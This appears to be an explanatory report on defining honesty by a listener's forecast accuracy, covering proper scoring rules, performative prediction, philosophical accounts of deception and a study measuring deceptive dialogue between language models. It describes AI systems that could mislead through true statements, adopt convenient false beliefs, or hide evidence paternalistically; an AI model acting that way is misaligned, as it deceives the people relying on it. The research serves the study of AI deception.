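# Predictive definitions of honesty when the speaker can influence what happens next

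## Forecasts, scoring rules and outcomes that react to a forecast

A predictive definition of honesty counts a statement as honest if the speaker expects it to make the listener's forecasts more accurate. The speaker may be a weather forecaster, a mayor or an AI system, and the listener may act on what they hear. The definition appeals to people who build AI systems because they can measure the accuracy of a listener's forecasts and train a system to improve it. The tools for this come from the theory of probability forecasts, which gives exact rules for scoring a forecast against what happens. These rules work as intended only when the forecast does not affect the event, but many forecasts do.

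In July 2011, for example, officials in Los Angeles warned that a weekend closure of the 405 Freeway would cause "Carmageddon". Mayor Antonio Villaraigosa said that 16 and 17 July would be "an absolute nightmare". According to Access Magazine's *Carmageddon in LA* (2015), the warnings reached nearly every adult of driving age in Southern California. The Los Angeles Times' *In ‘Carmageddon,’ some see road map for the future* reported that "the exact opposite" of epic gridlock happened. The radio station KCRW put the freeway's usual weekend traffic at about 500,000 drivers and reported that they stayed away that weekend. Traffic was also light on the other freeways, the canyon roads and the city streets, because people drove less.

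The mayor may well have believed his forecast, but it was wrong, largely because other people believed it too. Some of the warnings were more careful and predicted monumental jams if motorists ignored the advice to keep away. Motorists took the advice, so nobody found out whether those warnings were right. A forecast of empty roads would presumably have been wrong too, because drivers who believed it would have filled them.

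### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 that the speaker attaches to an event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is the squared difference (p − y)², and lower is better. A speaker who gives a traffic jam a probability of 0.7 loses 0.09 if the jam happens and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The same speaker scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if the jam happens and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it does not. With its sign reversed, the logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

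Squaring the difference, instead of just taking it, gives forecasters a reason to state their real probabilities. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on the problem of creating this incentive in the 1950s. In a letter about that work, McCarthy (1981) described a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows. The client must first find a payment rule that gives the weatherman a reason to state the probabilities he really holds.

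Scoring a forecast by the absolute difference |p − y|, where p is the stated probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, can encourage exaggeration. Suppose a weatherman believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. His expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if he says 0.7, but only 0.3 if he says 1.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier loss is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of the event. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so:

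Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The speaker controls p, which appears only in the first term. That term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the unique best report is the true probability, q. In practice the speaker has only a belief about q, and by the same algebra the best report is then the probability the speaker believes.

The first term, (p − q)², is the divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second, q(1 − q), is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the event itself is. With q = 0.7, the values are as follows.

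| Forecast p | Divergence | Entropy | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | infinite |

The last column gives the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. It too is lowest at 0.7, because the logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it also splits into a divergence and an entropy, which is 0.61 here. The two rules penalize errors differently. If an event has probability 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier loss, but the overconfident 0.9 is clearly worse under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also gives a forecast of 1 an infinite loss if the event doesn't happen.

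Even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss equal to the entropy. The entropy is highest, at 0.25, when the event has an even chance, falls to 0.09 when q is 0.9, and is zero when the event is certain. A mediocre forecaster in a desert town can therefore have a lower average loss than an excellent one on a rainy coast. This doesn't distort incentives as long as nobody can relocate the forecaster or change the weather, because the entropy is then a constant and the score can improve only if the divergence falls.

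### The assumption behind properness

The proof treats q as a fixed number. McCarthy listed this as an assumption in his 1956 paper on the value of information. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes his condition that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without mentioning it.

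It allows the listener to act on the forecast. McCarthy's client chooses an action after hearing the weatherman, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather. A farmer who hears that rain is likely brings in the hay, which changes how much he loses if it rains but not the chance of rain. Problems arise when the listener's response to a forecast changes the probability of the event, as it did on the 405. A forecast that has this effect is called performative.

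To drop McCarthy's assumption, Oesterheld and colleagues replace the fixed q with a function f, here called the influence function, where f(p) is the probability of the event once the speaker has announced p. For an eclipse, f is flat, since the announcement doesn't change the probability. For a traffic jam, it slopes downwards. Suppose, for illustration, that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the mayor announces a jam with probability 0.9, enough drivers stay at home to bring the real probability down to 0.45. If he announces 0.2, the real probability is 0.8. If he announces 0.6, the real probability is also 0.6.

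That last forecast is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after the speaker has announced it, so f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honest prediction because a listener can plan around a forecast of 0.6 if the real probability is 0.6, but not around a forecast of 0.9 if the real probability is 0.45. The standard is demanding because the speaker must report what will be true after the listener has reacted, so a mayor who sincerely reports what he would have expected had he kept quiet does not meet it.

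Putting f(p) in place of q, the expected Brier loss becomes:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The speaker's choice of p now affects the entropy as well as the other term, so "the best forecast" can mean two different things, and researchers have a name for each.

A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when its own effect on the outcome counts. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score under the outcome probabilities it produces. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced both terms in *Performative Prediction* and illustrated them with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. In one numerical version of their example, a forecast of p makes the probability of heads f(p) = 0.62 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

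- Announcing 0.65 is performatively stable. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.65, and the expected loss is all entropy: 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
- Announcing 0.70 is performatively optimal. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.66, so the forecast is off by four points, but the expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.2260.

Here the speaker gets the best possible score by stating a probability that the speaker knows to be wrong, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is usually the case under mild conditions. Performatively stable forecasts avoid this problem. If the outcome probability is held fixed at f(p), the value that announcing p produced, then the unique best report under a strictly proper rule is f(p) itself, so p can be the best response only if p = f(p). A single probability forecast is therefore performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

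The word "stable" comes from what happens when a forecaster keeps revising. In the traffic example, suppose a mayor starts at 0.9 and each time announces the probability that resulted from his last forecast. His forecasts go from 0.9 to 0.45, then to 0.675, 0.5625 and 0.619, and converge on 0.6 because the error halves at every step. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeatedly retraining a machine learning model converges on a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the world reacts weakly enough. If the reaction is stronger, the process may never converge. With f(p) = 1 − p, for example, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 for ever, although 0.5 would be accurate.

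### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

Economists and sociologists argued about forecasts that affect their own outcomes long before machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, was pessimistic about them. He wrote *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting", 1928) when many of his colleagues hoped to chart the economy with new statistics. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes the outcome, so the forecast will fail. He thought this separated forecasts about society from forecasts about nature, and that better economic theory or statistics alone would not solve the problem.

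The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in 1948. His "self-fulfilling prophecy" starts from a false view of a situation and leads to behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true" (quoted in the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). He illustrated it with an invented bank run, in which the belief that the bank will fail alone brings it down, and applied it mainly to racial discrimination. His concept is narrower than that of a fixed point because the prophecy has to be false at the outset. It excludes an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse, which is a fixed point even though it doesn't cause the eclipse.

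Two 1954 papers responded to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied price forecasts, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may switch to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Both papers showed that at least one accurate public forecast exists if the outcome reacts continuously to the forecast, with no sudden jumps.

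For a single probability, Simon's argument can be shown on a graph. The forecast p runs along the bottom of a square, from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability f(p) runs up the side, also from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome agree on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The outcome after a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge, which lies on or above the diagonal, and the outcome after a forecast of 1 is a point on the right edge, which lies on or below it. Any unbroken line that joins these two points inside the square must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast there is accurate. In the traffic example, the line runs from 0.9 on the left edge down to 0.4 on the right and crosses the diagonal at 0.6. With more than two possible outcomes, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

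This refutes the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves. It does not show that forecasters can find the accurate forecast, because they would need to know how people would react in order to read it off the graph. John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations nonetheless drew on the 1954 proofs, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), although Modigliani and Simon both disapproved of the resulting theory.

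Others attacked the premises. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The sociologist Richard Henshel objected to the assumption of continuity and concluded that the theorem rarely applies to real societies. The strength of his objection depends on who reacts to the forecast. The combined reaction of half a million drivers, each with a different tolerance for traffic, is close to smooth. But a single government that imposes social distancing once a forecast passes some threshold reacts abruptly, and in that case an accurate forecast may not exist.

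More recent work largely removes the worry about finding an accurate forecast, but shows that an accurate forecast can be uninformative. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who may randomise, and who can observe how outcomes respond, can always find forecasts that are accurate on average. The method is efficient and does not require continuity. But Perdomo also constructed cases where these forecasts match the outcomes perfectly and explain none of the variation in them. If announcing 50 percent keeps an event at 50 percent, the announcement is accurate but nearly useless, and a different announcement might have made the event far more predictable. Perdomo concludes that accuracy alone, the standard used in the debate since Morgenstern, is too weak.

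Machine learning researchers came to the subject late because their field's standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that models don't affect. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave the problem its current name. "Performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it, as when someone apologizes by saying "I apologize." The paper's leading example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The economists studied a single public forecast that moves a price or an election, whereas here a model makes a separate prediction about each person, and each prediction can change that person's outcome. In place of the influence function f(p), the paper uses a "distribution map" from a model's parameters to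 the data that appear once the model is in use. The influence function is the special case in which the model is a single forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can achieve a low loss when its predictions affect outcomes. It can fit the world as it stands, which they call learning, or move the world to a state in which low losses are easier to get, which they call steering. It is impossible to tell from the loss alone which of the two has happened.

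The field has since grown quickly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and uses two hospital models to show the range of effects. The first model estimates a patient's risk of readmission soon after discharge. If a high score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the prediction appears to have been wrong. The second estimates the risk of death. If a high score leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the prediction appears to have been right, so the second model seems better when judged by accuracy alone.

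*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with much better methods for stable points than for optimal ones. Developers can check that a model is stable using only the data that the model itself produces, but to check that it is optimal, they need to know what every alternative model would have produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues also know of no dataset that records how a real population's outcomes change from one deployed model to the next. Collecting one would mean releasing many models on real people, which would be very expensive and sometimes unethical. Experiments therefore rely on reactions that researchers specify themselves, either in wholly synthetic data or added to a real but static dataset.

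## Honesty defined by beliefs, by truth and by the listener's forecasts

The predictive definition of honesty has two older alternatives, one based on what the speaker believes and the other on whether the statement is true. The three definitions are easiest to compare when the speaker cannot influence the event. A used car, for example, either already has a fault or doesn't, so the seller's words can change only what the buyer expects.

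### Belief and truth

*Truthful AI* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans and colleagues, gives separate rules for honesty and truthfulness in AI systems. An honest system believes everything it states, and a truthful system states only things that are true. This report calls the first rule "sincerity", since the dispute is over what honesty is. A system that states nothing satisfies both rules.

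Evans points out that a system which believes the Earth is flat can say so sincerely, though the statement is false. If the same system says the Earth is round, it is truthful but insincere.

Evans and colleagues think developers should aim for truthfulness, partly because sincerity has two weaknesses. A system that would gain from telling customers that a product is safe has an incentive to come to believe it, a problem called strategic delusion. Sincerity also permits careless mistakes. Their practical standard therefore requires systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

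*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) replies that both weaknesses come from defining honesty too simply. Under its more demanding definition, a statement can be dishonest because it gives the listener reason to distrust the speaker, as a careless falsehood does even if the speaker believes it. Part of the test then concerns the listener rather than the speaker's mind, and the predictive definition relies on the listener even more.

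### The listener's gain

Zack Davis, who writes about language and deception on the forum LessWrong, has called speech deceptive when it makes listeners' predictions less accurate and the speaker knew enough to avoid this. Davis also requires that the speaker resist correction, so someone who makes an arithmetic error and immediately retracts it is only mistaken. Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a more formal version, in which a signal is deceptive if it worsens the logarithmic score of the receiver's forecast and benefits the sender.

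Reversing the first half of this account gives a definition of honesty. Let q be the probability that the speaker gives to an event, b the forecast the listener would otherwise have made, and r(m) the listener's forecast after hearing the message m. The gain that the speaker expects from the message is the expected Brier loss without it minus the expected Brier loss with it:

G(m) = (b − q)² − (r(m) − q)²

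The entropy part of the loss, q(1 − q), is the same in both cases and cancels. It no longer cancels once the message can change the event. A message is honest if G(m) is positive and dishonest if it is negative. If the message bears on several questions, the speaker adds up the gains, giving each question k a weight wₖ:

G(m) = Σ wₖ [(bₖ − qₖ)² − (rₖ(m) − qₖ)²]

To apply the formula, somebody has to decide whose probability q is, which questions get a weight, whether b is the forecast after silence or after the best message the speaker could have sent, and which listener r describes.

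The first choice is whether q, the probability used to calculate the listener's expected loss, should be the speaker's probability or the real one. Suppose a speaker is 90 percent sure that a mountain road is open and persuades a driver to raise her forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. By the speaker's probability, the driver's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If the real probability is only 0.1, it rises from 0.25 to 0.73. This is an honest mistake under the speaker's q but dishonest under the real q. The predictive definition uses the speaker's q, which fits the ordinary view that people can be honestly wrong. But this makes strategic delusion a problem again, because a system with a convenient false belief can expect to help its listeners while it misleads them. Anyone who scores listeners' forecasts against actual events, such as a developer training a system on those forecasts, is in effect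 using the real q.

### How to measure a misleading signal

Philosophers of biology needed a similar definition for animals. The traditional account defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so it excludes fireflies, which mislead one another without such intentions. It also excludes human cases in which nobody forms an outright belief, such as a large poker bet that creates just enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

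The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a replacement in *Signals* (2010). He works with sender-receiver games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver hears it and chooses an action. He calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one, and deceptive if the sender also sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Some AI researchers have adopted similar definitions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for example, sets aside whether a system has intentions and focuses on whether its signals lead people to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit it.

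Fallis and Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that Skyrms's test for a misleading signal is too broad. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. An onlooker turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so her probability for each of the other two rises from one third to one half. If the ball is under the second cup, she now assigns a higher probability to a false state, that the ball is under the first. By Skyrms's test, the empty cup therefore counts as a misleading signal, although she has only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup.

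Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Scoring rules can measure this accuracy. With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier loss is the sum of the squared errors across all outcomes. When the onlooker sees the empty cup, her Brier loss falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and her logarithmic loss from 1.10 to 0.69, so her probabilities become more accurate under both rules.

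They don't choose between the two rules, since the measures agree in most cases. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes a case where the measures disagree. A woman is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of her. She knows that two thirds of witnesses help and the rest point people the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness tells her it is in the south. She raises her probability for the south from 1/4 to 2/3 and sets off in the worst possible direction. But she has also ruled out east and west, so her probability for the north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3.

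The logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gives the true state, so her loss falls from 1.39 to 1.10. Her Brier loss rises from 0.75 to 0.89 because it also includes her misplaced confidence in the south. With the logarithmic score, the predictive definition would therefore count a lie that sends her the wrong way as honest. The Brier loss gives the right answer here, but neither rule depends on what the searcher will do with her forecast.

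### Silence or the best available message

The baseline b matters just as much. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with one of Skyrms's own games, retold as a story about an imaginary species. Females live on land, in water or in both, and a male who meets one must decide where to mate. When the female is amphibious, she gets a payoff of 10 on the beach and 2 in the water, while the male gets 8 on the beach and 10 in the water. If land-dwelling and amphibious females send the same signal, the male can't tell them apart and mates with either kind on the beach.

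Skyrms counts the amphibious female's signal as deceptive because he compares the result with what would happen if the male knew everything. The female gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. Whether the signal makes the male more accurate also depends on the baseline. If all three types are equally common, his Brier loss is 0.67 with no signal, 0.50 after the shared signal and 0 after full disclosure. The signal therefore reduces his loss by 0.17 compared with silence, but leaves it 0.50 higher than full disclosure, the best available message, would.

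Skyrms used a variant of this game to argue, against Kant, that everyone could deceive all the time. Don Fallis replied in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that the signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been, and so don't mislead her. Fallis and Lewis call this keeping someone in the dark. Martínez similarly objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

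Silence is a better baseline for a definition of honesty than the best available message. If the best message were the baseline, a doctor who protects another patient's secret would be dishonest, and so would anyone who gives a short answer when a long one would have been more informative. But silence can also be informative, as when a buyer asks about the brakes and the seller says nothing, so b has to be what the buyer would have thought if the subject hadn't come up.

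The condition that the sender benefits, which is meant to exclude accidents, also depends on the choice of baseline. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, which is more than the 0 she would get by revealing the truth but less than the 12 she would get from an uninformative signal. Natural selection would eliminate the misleading signal, so the receiver may be misled only by accident. Fallis and Lewis also drop Skyrms's requirement that the receiver lose out, since people tell white lies for the listener's own good. The predictive definition instead excludes accidents by making honesty depend on what the speaker expected.

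Even with silence as the baseline, judging signals by accuracy gives an odd result for the standard example of animal deception. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Davis gives probabilities for a version with invented species. Before any flash, a male expects a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. When predators first copy the mating flash, males still take it as proof of a mate, so their probability for a predator falls to 0 and the flash misleads them. Over many generations, males adapt until a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. The flash then doubles a male's probability for a predator, so a male who is about to meet one has a more accurate forecast than he had before the flash.

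Fallis and Lewis at first accepted the consequence that the adapted lure isn't deceptive, only sneaky. They later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* presents a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead. Davis adopts a similar solution from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Two fireflies of the same species both gain if the flash means "mate here", so the predator's flash is false. Both solutions require signals to have a meaning beyond their effect on the receiver's probabilities. That is a serious concession for a predictive definition, since part of its appeal is that it needs only forecasts and outcomes.

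### A true remark that misleads

Suppose the seller of a used car gives a brake fault a probability of 0.9, and the buyer gives it 0.5. The seller truthfully mentions that the car passed an inspection last month, and the buyer's forecast falls to 0.2. Calculated with the seller's probability, the buyer's expected Brier loss rises from 0.25 to 0.58. Under the predictive definition, the remark is dishonest even though it is sincere and true.

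The argument for this verdict is that the buyer will act on her forecast, which the seller knows he has made worse. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives further examples of deception without falsehood, including a news channel that suggests a group is unusually criminal by endlessly reporting its members' crimes. Suppose members of the group commit 10 percent of crimes, and the channel reports all of those and one in nine of the others. Half of the reported crimes are then theirs. Every report is accurate, but a viewer who treats the reports as a fair sample will think the next crime has a 0.5 probability of being committed by a member of the group, when the right figure is 0.1. Tarsney thinks AI systems should meet a stricter standard than people because they will be able to mislead in this way on a much larger scale, and perhaps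 more skilfully.

A system that has a reason to mislead might also respond to a ban on false statements by misleading people without making any. The essay *Truthfulness standards and credibility* compares such a ban to forbidding a strong chess program to give checkmate with its queen. An ordinary player would still lose just as often, but in different ways.

However, the predictive definition makes speakers responsible for inferences that listeners draw themselves. Evans and colleagues suggest that listeners can protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would judge the last statement misleading. A truthful system would have to answer correctly, which would make the misleading hint explicit. This would protect the car buyer if she thought to ask. Tarsney objects that people can't question an advertisement or a political message, and that a capable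 system could discourage the right questions.

Another practical difficulty is that a speaker can avoid misleading people only with a good model of how they will react. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* points out that a system with such a model would also be able to predict when a user is unlikely to check a false claim, which would make falsehoods harder to catch. The verdict on the car seller still seems right, because he knows exactly how his remark will affect the buyer, but the same verdict is less convincing for a speaker who can only guess at the effect.

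### A false statement that helps

Suppose a listener halves every risk estimate she hears. The speaker believes the probability of a flood is 0.4, and the listener would put it at 0.1 if he said nothing.

| What the speaker says | Listener's forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| "0.4" (his real belief) | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| "0.8" | 0.4 | 0.24 |

Both statements improve on silence, so both count as honest when silence is the baseline, but the false one has the larger gain. If the baseline is the best available message, the sincere statement has a gain of −0.04 and counts as dishonest.

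A defender of this result can argue that a woman deciding whether to leave her house needs to arrive at the right probability, and that the speaker has led her to it. If she halves his figures because she knows he doubles them, then "0.8" means 0.4 to both of them, and nobody is deceived. But this code doesn't work for probabilities above 0.5, since a speaker who believed the probability was 0.6 would have to announce 1.2.

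The argument is weaker if the speaker might be wrong about the listener. A listener who takes "0.8" at face value has an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 if the speaker had said "0.4". The false figure is therefore the better choice only if he is more than 80 percent sure that she halves what she hears. Similarly, it is the better choice for a public announcement only if more than 80 percent of the audience halve what they hear. If half of them do, the best single figure is 0.48, which is not what he believes and leaves nobody with a forecast of 0.4.

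Her reason for halving his number also matters. If she thinks that speakers exaggerate, she will correctly infer that he believes 0.4. If she is instead an optimist who thinks that experts overestimate risks, she will falsely believe that he puts the risk at 0.8, and she might rely on this belief later, for instance when she compares him with a second expert. In that case, he has improved her forecast of the flood but worsened her forecast of what he thinks, so the sign of G(m) depends on the weight given to the question of what he thinks.

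Tarsney objects to paternalism. A system designed to give people the beliefs that the evidence supports might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects, to stop them from overreacting and lead them to the correct conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Allowing this would in practice let developers or regulators decide which beliefs the system promotes. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The consent test is relevant here because the optimist might well object if she learned that the speaker had doubled the figure to get past her judgment.

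A simpler reply is that he could have said more. If he says "0.4, and I am not exaggerating" and she stops halving, her expected loss is also 0.24. The false figure is better only if the alternative is the sincere figure without an explanation, or if explanations don't work. A definition could require both sincerity and a positive gain. This would rule out the seller's remark about the inspection as well as the doubled risk, and it seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by honesty. But a developer would then need to know what the system believes, which a definition by forecasts might have made unnecessary.

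### Definitions by intention and by reflection

Ward and colleagues (2023) keep intention in their definition but express it in terms of behaviour. As Tarsney reports it, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Ward and colleagues formalise this in structural causal games, diagrams that show how agents' choices and other variables affect one another. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says they replace belief with "acceptance", where an agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though certain that the proposition is true. To identify what an agent believes, researchers change what it observes and see whether its behaviour changes.

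An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains this test with a game between a defender, who is occasionally weak, and an attacker, who attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender always stands firm, even when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would be content to retreat when weak, which would reveal the weakness. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack by standing firm.

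On this definition, the car seller deceives the buyer if the brakes are faulty, she acts as though they are sound, he doesn't, and he made the remark to get her to act that way. True statements can therefore be deceptive, just as they can be dishonest under the predictive definition. But acceptance is all or nothing. A buyer who lowers her forecast to 0.2 and still pays for a brake check hasn't accepted anything false, although her forecast is much worse. Whether the seller deceives her also depends on luck. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that the brakes are sound, and if they are, the same remark made for the same reason isn't deception, though he is dishonest under the predictive definition either way.

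Tarsney wants a definition that doesn't depend on the speaker's mind. In his account, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think. In the formula, this replaces the speaker's q with the probability the listener would endorse under those conditions.

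This changes the verdict on the doubled flood risk. If the listener would settle on 0.4 after studying the records, the false figure brings her closer to that and is not deceptive about the flood. But Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well under semi-ideal conditions, so the optimist might study everything and still settle on 0.2. The sincere "0.4" would then bring her to exactly 0.2, while "0.8" would take her past it. This standard protects people from a speaker who thinks he knows better, but it sometimes protects their mistakes too.

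Tarsney's restriction to public information can miss deception about facts that only the speaker knows. Suppose the seller suspects a fault because he has heard the brakes grinding, but there is no record of it. A buyer who had seen every public document might also settle on 0.2, and then the remark about the inspection wouldn't be deceptive by Tarsney's standard. The same problem would arise with facts that only an AI system knows, including facts about itself. The predictive definition handles these cases better because it uses what the speaker knows.

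### Every statement misleads about something

The remaining choice in the formula is which questions count. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* considers an AI system that describes a man named Steve as "the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game". The listener will revise many of her guesses about Steve, perhaps about his age, his manners and whether he would suit a job, so checking whether he would really wear slippers misses the point. Some of her new guesses will be more accurate than the old ones and others less.

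If a statement is misleading whenever it makes even one of the listener's guesses worse, then almost every statement is misleading. Claiming ignorance doesn't avoid the problem, because when a system that knows a lot about a subject says it has "no idea" about some question, the listener may wrongly infer that the question is unusually difficult.

If honesty only requires that the listener's guesses improve on balance, a speaker can hide a serious error among trivial improvements. Suppose a remark about Steve improves ten unimportant guesses by 0.02 each and worsens by 0.15 the one that matters, whether he can be trusted with money. With equal weights the total gain is +0.05, so the remark counts as honest. If the question about money has five times the weight of each of the others, the total is −0.55 and the remark no longer counts as honest.

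Somebody therefore has to set the weights. A speaker who sets his own can give more weight to the questions on which he did well. A developer who sets them for everyone claims to know, as *Truthfulness standards and credibility* puts it, what would be important to anyone in any context. Listeners have the best claim to decide, but they often don't realise which of their beliefs a remark has changed.

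The most natural solution is to weight questions by the decisions that the listener faces. Davis's *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* gives a case where this works. During a pandemic, a health agency advises the public not to buy filtered masks because it fears that panic buying will leave doctors without them. The advice might succeed in directing masks to doctors. But people who take it as information about how to avoid disease will make worse forecasts on the question they are deciding, so it is dishonest under the predictive definition even if it saves lives. Davis sees the important difference as between messages that help people see what matters for their decisions and messages designed to control those decisions.

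Weighting by decisions doesn't fully answer the objection, because a speaker often can't know what listeners will later decide. This is least of a problem when the listener chooses the question herself, as when a buyer asks whether the brakes work.

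## Measuring and training AI systems by what their listeners predict

To score a conversation by its effect on the listener, a researcher has to decide what is true, what baseline to use, which questions count and who the listener is, because the formula for G(m) leaves these open. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, made these choices for conversations in which one language model tries to persuade another. For most of these conversations, they listed a few facts and weighted them equally. The baseline is what the listener believed before the conversation. They call the resulting measure belief misalignment.

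### Belief misalignment

In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to come and see a house. The facts are whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. After each message from the seller, another language model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer now believes about all five. Let φₖ be 1 if the house has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and let bₖ and rₖ be the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's n messages. Then:

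Belief misalignment = (1/n) Σ (|rₖ − φₖ| − |bₖ − φₖ|)

A positive score means the buyer ended up further from the truth. In one example, a buyer starts by believing the house has all five features, but it has no garage or basement. The seller answers truthfully in three messages, the buyer's errors fall from two to none, and the score is −2/3.

This is the gain G(m) with the facts in place of the speaker's probabilities and absolute errors in place of squared ones, apart from its sign and the division by n. Absolute errors encourage exaggeration, as they did for the weatherman, but that does no harm here because the seller knows the facts.

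In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide up books, hats and balls, neither knowing how much the other values each item. Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,000 conversations, asked 20 people to rate 60 of them for deceptiveness, and compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
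|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive a judge model finds each message, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that give false information | 0.61 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How far the listener's beliefs move away from the facts | 0.79 |

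The two measures that follow the listener's beliefs, belief misalignment and deceptive regret, agree best with people's judgments. Belief misalignment has the higher correlation, 0.79, but with only 60 conversations its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead could be due to chance. A better reason to prefer it is that deceptive regret gives the truthful house seller a bad score simply because he changed the buyer's mind a lot.

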